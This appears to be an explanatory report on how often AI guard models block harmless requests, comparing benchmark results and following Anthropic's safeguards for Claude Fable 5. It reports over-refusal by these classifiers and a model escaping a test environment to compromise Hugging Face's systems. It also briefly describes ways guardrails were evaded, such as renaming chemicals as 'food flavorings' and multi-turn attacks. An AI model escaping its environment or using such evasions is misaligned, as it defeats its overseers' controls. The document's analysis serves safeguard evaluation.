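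Llama Guard 3 also did well on OR-Bench, rejecting 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.2%) in *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to run guard models on encrypted messages. It rejected 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%), so prompts designed to provoke false positives did so at only a slightly higher rate than everyday requests. By contrast, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that adding one guard model more than doubled the share of unanswered prompts on the same benchmark.

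### Provocative prompts and ordinary traffic

In *PGuard* (November 2026), a team at Alibaba ran a range of guard models on both tests and on two collections meant to represent ordinary use: the everyday instructions in Alpaca and the chatbot logs in WildChat. The table gives the share of users' messages each model flagged.

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
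| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| GradSafe | 14.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | 14.5% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 7.1% |

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, is unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark despite the similar name. PGuard is Alibaba's own product, an add-on that reads the main model's internal signals instead of running a second model. The table shows one of PGuard's three versions.

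Results on the two over-refusal tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, differ, and neither set predicts how much a guard model will flag on WildChat. YuFeng-XGuard flagged almost nothing on OR-Bench but a tenth of WildChat. GradSafe was the worst of the seven on XSTest and the best on WildChat. When Alibaba moved PGuard to a newer main model, its rate on OR-Bench rose almost sixfold while its rate on WildChat stayed about the same. A bank that picked a guard model by its OR-Bench score could easily end up with one that blocks more of its customers' messages.

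Several models flagged a larger share of WildChat than of the tests designed to provoke false positives. Real users send public chatbots many explicit and abusive messages, so some of the WildChat flags are correct unless the sample excludes all such messages. The WildChat column is therefore safer to read as an upper limit on false positives, even though Alibaba presents the data as benign traffic.

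In *TRACE* (August 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues took their harmless prompts from those that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. They added harmful prompts from another collection and had three language models vote on every label. PolyGuard wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 15.0% of WildChat that it flagged in Alibaba's test. It missed 9.6% of the harmful ones, and Wu and colleagues single it out among the 18 guard models they tested for balancing the two kinds of error on prompts. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models leaned heavily towards false positives. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and several others tended to miss violations instead.

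Guard models usually make fewer false positives when they check the reply instead of the prompt. In Alibaba's test, WildGuard flagged 8.6% of OR-Bench prompts but only 0.2% of the replies to them, and Qwen3Guard's rate fell from 7.7% to 1.4%. A reply about killing a process, for example, contains computer commands that make the harmless meaning obvious. One exception is PolyGuard, which flagged 3.8% of XSTest's prompts and 21.8% of the replies.

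### Medicine, finance and law

Professionals often ask about dangerous subjects in their work. Li and colleagues, whose error rates were used for the strict and lenient guard models in the bank's threshold example, published their medical study in June 2026. Language models drafted 1,100 high-risk queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and people with medical training filtered and rewrote them. About 40% are disguised as professional questions, for instance as research for a toxicology report. The comparison set is 1,000 harmless questions from a collection based on the United States medical licensing exam.

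| Guard model | High-risk queries blocked, of 1,100 | Recall from that count | Recall as printed | Harmless questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 96.6% | 97.5% | 38 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 94.9% | 98.5% | 53 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 506 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 2 |

The printed recall figures for ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian don't match the counts beside them. If ShieldGemma's recall is 98.5%, it catches more violations than Granite Guardian but produces more false positives, whereas at 94.9% it is worse on both measures. Granite Guardian was the strict model in the bank's example, and using its lower recall figure would reduce the violations caught there from about 98 in 100 to about 97.

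Llama Guard's 74 false positives include a question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients, and another about the infusion rates at which two intensive-care drugs suppress breathing and how to prevent it. A nurse could ask either on an ordinary shift. Like the high-risk queries, both mention a drug together with a life-threatening effect. Most exam questions are probably easier for a guard model, because they tend to describe a patient at length and so don't resemble a short request for a lethal dose. Clinicians also type short questions, so the false positive rate in a hospital could be higher than 7.4%.

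Li and colleagues also measured how Llama Guard changed the replies of a main model, Llama 3.1 8B, to the high-risk queries. Without the guard model, 1.6% of the replies were unsafe, and a score for safe, useful guidance averaged 96 out of 100. With it, unsafe replies fell to 0.1% and the guidance score fell to 1.3. Llama Guard's blocks were correct under a policy that prohibits the questions, but almost all of them were false positives under one that prohibits only dangerous answers, because the main model already answered nearly all the questions safely.

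Wu and colleagues report that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless exchange about finance because it misclassified a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. It flagged the user's question as well as the answer, although the category it applied covers biased, inaccurate or reckless *responses*. The model seems to have applied a rule for outputs to an input.

For law, the results of Kang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their Poly-Guard benchmark pairs violations with harmless rewrites, so about half of its examples are violations. On such a test, with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

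F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*).

On legal rules, Llama Guard 2, a 2024 model, had a recall of 87% and an F1 of 62%, which gives a false positive rate of about 92%. Granite Guardian's rate is about 11%. On financial rules, the rates are about 74% for Llama Guard 2 and about 4% for Granite Guardian. The published scores seem to be averages over many risk categories, so these estimates are imprecise, but Llama Guard 2 clearly flagged most of the harmless rewrites. Wu and colleagues also found that it over-blocks.

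Difficult material seems to make the problem worse within a subject, as it did for Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers on very hard science questions.

### Quoted material and fiction

Suppose a bank customer gets a text message telling her to move her savings into a "guaranteed" fund by midnight. She pastes it into the bank's chat and asks whether the bank sent it. A guard model that checks for investment advice or fraud will detect both in her message, but she isn't violating the policy, because she is only quoting the text. Blocking her would be one of the worst ways the bank could respond.

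XSTest partly covers this with its questions about definitions and historical crimes, but an overall score doesn't show how a model did on them. Even a separate score for each type would be imprecise, because there are only 25 prompts of each.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In TRACE, Wu and colleagues had guard models judge the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately. Average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard, which had the best balance of errors on reasoning, still wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe passages. The evidence is indirect, but discussion of harmful material is probably one cause, because a model working out why it should decline a request usually has to restate it first. Reasoning is also long and rambling, which could make it hard to judge.

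Fiction raises a similar difficulty. Writing about a crime in a novel isn't planning one, but attackers often disguise prohibited requests as stories. Some of the high-risk queries in the medical study use role-play or a fictional frame. A publisher would therefore need to include permitted stories with violent or criminal plots in its training data as near misses.

Too much tolerance for fiction causes the opposite error. In another case from TRACE, gpt-oss-safeguard passed comic writing labelled unsafe for its crude sexual content. The model's explanation gave the humour as a reason to consider the writing harmless, a judgement some companies would share.

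### Other languages

*PGuard* reports that WildGuard's F1 was 87% on users' messages in an English benchmark and 73% on messages in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell only from 89% to 87%. WildGuard's lower score could come from blocking more harmless messages, missing more violations, or both.

In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 made fewer false positives in other languages than in English, but it also missed many more violations. A low false positive rate in Portuguese could therefore mean that the model handles Portuguese poorly and so flags fewer messages, whether or not they violate the policy.

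Wu and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 guard models had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones, the reverse of the usual worry about English-trained models. They conclude that guard models generally judge Chinese content better. But F1 also rises when a larger share of the examples are violations, so the mix of prompts in each language may explain part of the gap. Several of the best models in the comparison also come from Chinese companies.

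These tests group messages by language, not dialect. A bank in Glasgow or Zurich would learn more about false positives from testing a few hundred permitted messages written the way its customers write than from a national average.

### Long conversations and long policies

Longer input gives a guard model more context but also more opportunities to make mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single messages in two subject areas, code generation and cybersecurity. Of the 14 guard models left after excluding the weakest, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages for code generation, and 13 did for cybersecurity. A request to scan a network is ambiguous on its own, but the rest of the conversation may reveal whose network it is.

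Attackers can hide their purpose in a long conversation. In tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 let through only 3% of one family of single-message attacks but 98.5% of attacks that built up a harmful request over several turns. A company that responds by making its guard model stricter on long conversations will probably also block some innocent ones.

Long policies may also raise false positives. Shieldstral's results under Bluesky's policy and the errors involving exceptions in SafePyramid suggest this, although both tests were unusual in other ways.

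### Few flags can mean many misses

A filter can avoid false positives by flagging almost nothing. In the 2025 Poly-Guard results, some commercial filters tended toward this on rules outside the usual list of harms. The table gives recall, so a low number means the filter missed many violations.

| Source of the rules | Granite Guardian 3B | Llama Guard 4 | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI omni-moderation | Microsoft Azure |
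|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 82% | 55% | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| EU AI Act | 79% | 4% | 27% | 9% | 1.3% |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | 88% | 3% | 36% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Human resources (service firms) | 89% | 24% | 43% | 6% | 3% |
| Finance | 86% | 61% | 53% | 9% | 0% |
| Law | 74% | 66% | 33% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Education | 84% | 23% | 44% | 4% | 2% |
| Code generation | 55% | 29% | 37% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
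| Cybersecurity | 90% | 76% | 80% | 47% | 2% |

Azure's filter caught about one in 77 violations of rules drawn from the EU AI Act, and OpenAI's older text-moderation service caught none. The Act's prohibitions include subliminal manipulation, and the benchmark also covers subjects such as bias in insurance. A filter for hatred, violence and sexual content isn't designed to flag a polite request for help with either, so these filters may still do their intended job well. But a bank that tested Azure's filter only on permitted messages would probably see very few false positives and could wrongly conclude that the filter was accurate.

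Granite Guardian caught 79% of violations of the same rules, but by the formula above, it also flagged roughly half of the harmless examples. Its F1 of 68% was the best of all 19 systems on these rules. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67% on a test where half the examples are violations, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%.

Kang and colleagues also note that the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion version (48.5% against 42.3%), and take this as evidence that size alone doesn't make a guard model better. The smaller model's recall was between 44% and 53% in every area, and its F1 between 46% and 52%, which is about what random guessing would give. The result shows that the larger model did badly on these rules, but it is only weak evidence that small models do well.

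### Why the rates differ so much between papers

ShieldGemma's results conflict across the three studies. In one, the two-billion-parameter version caught about 95% of the high-risk medical queries with a false positive rate of 5.3%. In Poly-Guard it caught none of the violations of financial, legal or EU rules, and in TRACE it flagged far too much. Its training covers four kinds of harm, including dangerous content, which would explain why it detects poisoning but misses insider trading. The over-blocking in TRACE must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the threshold.

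Different thresholds for classifying content as unsafe explain some of the differences in results. In the PGuard comparison, Alibaba counted messages that Qwen3Guard labels controversial as unsafe. Counting them as safe would have lowered the model's false positive rates of 12.9% on XSTest and 13.0% on WildChat, or left them unchanged. NVIDIA's Aegis guard model has a permissive version and a defensive version, which treat doubtful content differently. In Poly-Guard, the permissive version caught 32% of violations of financial rules and the defensive version caught 61%.

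The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples a benchmark uses. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.7% of the replies to XSTest's prompts but 14.8% of the safe answers in TRACE. Most of TRACE's prompts are harmful, and the guard model receives the prompt along with the answer. Some of its false positives were probably safe answers to harmful prompts, which a test of harmless prompts doesn't include.

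What counts as harmful also differs between benchmarks. Islam and colleagues trained one version of ARBITER on WildGuardMix, a dataset of labelled prompts, and tested it on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on two other datasets.

| Test set | False positive rate | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| ToxicChat | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 38.5% | 7.8% |

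The same model wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's deliberately provocative prompts and 38.5% of the prompts labelled safe in AEGIS 2.0. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to be eight times as confusing as provocative ones, so the people who labelled the two datasets probably drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The model would then have learned a different standard from the one used in AEGIS 2.0. Another version, trained on AEGIS 2.0, wrongly flagged only 13.5% of that dataset's safe prompts but missed more violations (14.0%).

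The disagreement is clearest for exam questions. Li and colleagues count medical exam questions as harmless, and Anthropic does the same with hard science questions. But in the PGuard comparison, Alibaba's examples of risky content included multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Qwen3Guard's streaming version had an F1 of just 4% on the biology questions. The comparison counts unflagged questions as misses, but a university would want its students to be able to ask many of them. The PGuard variant that did best across the cyber and weapons tests also had the highest average over-refusal rate of the six, at 16.1%.

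Even a few wrong labels can distort a low false positive rate. Let *e* be the share of "harmless" examples that are really violations. The benchmark will then report a rate of

(1 − *e*)*f* + *er*.

Suppose a guard model has a true false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 90%, and 5% of the examples labeled harmless are actually harmful. The measured false positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 5% × 90%, or 6.4%. More than two thirds of the apparent false positives are correct flags. If the developers then raised recall to 100%, the measured rate would increase to 6.9%, even though the model had improved.

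Voting by language models doesn't remove this problem, because the models can make the same mistake. In TRACE, people relabelled an example only when none of the models on the winning side could cite an exact passage supporting its verdict, so a wrong verdict backed by a quotation would not be reviewed.

### Policies that permit what general lists forbid

A harm-reduction charity may want its assistant to discuss which drug combinations are most dangerous and how to recognise an overdose, and a security-testing firm needs working examples of attacks. General lists of harms prohibit much of this content, and general benchmarks often label it as a violation. Blocking it then raises a guard model's recall on the benchmark, even though the same decision is a false positive for the charity or the firm.

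Changing the policy text may not help much, since DynaGuard-8B kept most of its flags after the Johns Hopkins team deleted the violated rule. A fixed-category guard model is even harder to adjust, because the company can usually only switch off a whole category. The charity would have to give up all protection against requests about illegal drugs to stop the false positives.

"Benign" in a benchmark therefore means permitted under the policy of whoever wrote the labels. Some examples, such as the question about killing a process, would be harmless almost anywhere, but for many others the label depends on the product. A hospital should answer the question about sedation in intensive care, but a homework app for children could reasonably decline it, and a guard model would be right to flag it there.

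The bank has the same problem because its policy is stricter than the benchmark's. "Should I pay off my mortgage or invest the money?" is harmless by any general standard, but it asks for the personal advice that the bank's rule forbids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's guard model flags 20 of 200 money questions that a public benchmark labels harmless, a false positive rate of 10%. Marta then relabels all 200 under the bank's own policy for inputs and finds that 12 ask for personal investment advice, of which the guard model flagged 11. That leaves 9 false positives among 188 permitted questions, or 4.8%, and one missed violation. Relabelling 200 short questions would take her an afternoon, and she would probably find a few more borderline ones to discuss with Jonas.

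## What deployed products show about false positives

Benchmarks test guard models on selected messages, so they don't measure how often a guard model flags what a product's users actually send. Usually only the company that runs the product can measure that. Anthropic has published several such figures. In 2026 it also released a model whose guard models it knew would block a lot of harmless work, then spent months loosening them.

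### One query in 2,000

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the guard models that Anthropic had described a year earlier. The earlier design used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply, and attackers exploited this separation. For example, they told the main model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that checked it without the user's message.

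The new system judges the reply together with the question, in two stages. A *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal signals as that model writes, checks every exchange using almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second guard model, and the final score combines the two models' scores roughly equally. Checking an answer repeatedly can multiply false positives, as Na found. The team therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one suspicious word isn't enough to trigger an alarm, and heavily penalised confident false alarms.

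The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a guard model records verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The false positive rate was presumably lower, because some of those flags would have been correct. Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have blocked about one permitted query in 2,000.

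| System | Production queries flagged | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of guard models | 0.073% | 100% | 1.9 |
| One guard model that sees the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | 28% | 0.9 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% they report for the old design. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a nearly eightfold difference. But the 0.38% counted extra refusals in a sample of conversations, not flagged queries, and the team had since retrained the old design and reset its thresholds. The final system also flags slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its clearer gains are in robustness and efficiency. Anthropic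 puts the extra computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

When the team tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guard models did.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first filter checks for the topic, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is harmless if it only selects messages for closer review. If its flags change what the user receives, it will affect nearly everyone who works on that topic, which is roughly what happened with Claude Fable 5.

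### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable's new classifiers flag requests about topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

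Anthropic reroutes requests automatically only when a classifier intervenes, so the notice meant that the guard model was the cause. Fable itself rarely declined harmless requests in the system card's general safety tests, though those tests covered other subjects, such as wellbeing and bias.

In its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above because it counts sessions rather than queries. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, flagging 0.26% of requests would affect 5% of sessions. Real flags don't fall at random, because a biologist could trigger the guard model far more often than a novelist.

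Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This reasoning fits the cost rule, especially since a flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model.

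Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach in cybersecurity as a *safety margin*. The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The safety margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. If the policy is to reroute nearly all biology questions, a flag on a question about blood-test results is correct under that policy, and better training won't remove it. Anthropic still counts the flag as a false positive because the question is harmless, so a guard model can work as intended and still produce many false positives.

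### What early users found

Within days, people doing ordinary professional work reported being rerouted. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters firing were already spreading online, and that the filters looked "quite sensitive".

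Benchmark runs, unlike anecdotes, give a rough idea of how common false positives are. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing. If blocked questions were marked wrong and account for the whole drop, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the set. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers also performed poorly on GPQA.

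On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for the share of sessions diverted. The five-point gap roughly measures how much diversion lowers the pass rate, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

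### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Another Fable safeguard, meant to keep it from helping other companies build advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective at this work without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal signals. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The main model would still answer, and a user flagged by mistake would get a worse answer without being told, and so would not know to complain.

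Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within two days, the company made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others.

The apology, reprinted by Willison (2026), gives a technical argument for originally making the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives". If this is right, telling people that they have been blocked tends to require a wider margin, and so more blocks. But outsiders cannot check a claim of few false positives when users aren't told that a safeguard has acted on their requests. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

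### Tightening, then loosening

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. In the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by its own account programmers were getting more false positives to prevent a minor miss.

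Soon afterwards Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use. "Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
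| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, incident response, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

Incident response is on the benign list, so the reroutings Lee described look like false positives under Anthropic's rules, assuming the company applied the same categories at launch.

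Penetration testing is a harder case because a tester who breaks into a company's network with its permission asks for the same help as a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. A request rarely contains reliable evidence of either, and training a guard model on more examples can't make up for the missing information.

In August, Anthropic changed how its classifier handles biology. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model,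 and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

It is a good real-world example of the process the bank went through with its bond question. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't give the share it catches. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from the guard model distinguishing better and how much from it being more lenient.

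The figures for Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards in one passage, but another passage claims about 60% fewer *interventions* per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The two claims aren't equivalent, because an intervention can be correct. Anthropic also attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules are now allowed, which helps users but doesn't show that the guard model makes fewer mistakes.

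By then some users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks, according to Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models and spoke to Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) still described strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and directed organisations whose work these safeguards restrict to apply for Mythos.

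### Complaints from people who defend systems

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that safeguards meant for the general public hinder defenders. His main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

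Bianco doesn't identify the cloud model, say whether a guard model or the main model refused, or give a refusal rate. He recommends that security teams measure their own refusal rates, which would be more informative than anecdotes.

Bianco points out that attackers don't face this penalty, because they can pick a model that won't refuse. This is a good argument against blocking help that open-weight models already provide, since the block slows down only the defender. It is a weaker argument against blocking work that only the most capable models can do. Anthropic tries to draw its line for finding vulnerabilities at about that point, but admits that its safety margin also blocks much harmless work.

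In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

The guard model was probably responsible, because he complains that Claude sends users to an older model and to an application for an exemption, which is how Anthropic handles classifier blocks. Fixing a simple vulnerability is on Anthropic's benign list, so this was probably a false positive too. But it is unclear what he asked for just before the block. Proving that a flaw is real can mean writing an exploit, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. He says he has wanted to adapt published attack code on other occasions, to see whether it worked against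 his own services.

### Verified access

Anthropic checks who such users are and then relaxes the safeguards for them. The check supplies some of the information that a request lacks. The bank could similarly let its licensed advisers, logged in with staff accounts, ask questions that it blocks for customers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, as well as organisations.
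- *Red Team Access* covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as staff certifications or a redacted test report.
- *Specialized Access* covers testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, and in October within seven. By early December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, with high demand making Red Team Access take longer. Someone in the middle of a security incident can't wait two days, so the programme helps only people who apply before they need it.

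An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic, a contractor called Persona holds these images, and Anthropic can view them but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The developer objected to all of this. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, so he was not quite right that applicants lose any exemption. An individual without one must accept retention.

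Anthropic warns that approved members may still encounter false positives, both model refusals and classifier blocks, on work that their tier allows. A security firm needs separate approval before it can use the programme to serve clients. A similar programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved researchers access to Mythos.

### What complaints can and can't show

A detailed complaint can prove that a kind of error exists. Lee identified incident response as a problem area, and Anthropic can add such cases to its training data. One clear example is more useful for this than an average over millions of queries.

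Complaints are a poor guide to how often false positives happen, because nobody knows what share of wrongly blocked users complain. Suppose the bank receives eight complaints about blocked questions in a month. If one in 25 wrongly blocked customers complains, there were 200 false positives, about as many as the lenient guard model produced in the earlier example. If only one in 475 complains, there were 3,800, about as many as the strict model produced.

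The share of false positives that users complain about also varies between groups and products. Security professionals write blogs and talk to journalists, while a patient who gets a vaguer answer about her lab results may not notice the problem. Notices lead to more complaints, so a company that tells users about every fallback can look worse than one that doesn't. Some complaints are also about correct blocks. A penetration tester may have good reason to object to Anthropic's rule, but a guard model that blocks him in line with that rule hasn't produced a false positive.

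Missed violations produce even less feedback. An attacker who gets past a guard model has no reason to report it, and other users may not know that a rule exists. A bank customer will probably welcome a prohibited fund recommendation, and the bank may hear about it only if she loses money. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada began in a similar way.

Companies therefore have to look for misses, and what they find depends on who is looking. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the government already knew of Amazon's bypass, which was much narrower. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a bounty programme, for their two-stage system without the probe. Nobody in the programme found a single jailbreak that answered every target question in full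 detail, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

A company can also search its logs for false positives. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly for this purpose and partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Many business customers don't want Anthropic to keep their data at all. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, they will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control, and their own staff will by default do any human review. This protects confidential material, but it may also make Anthropic more dependent on what those customers choose to report.
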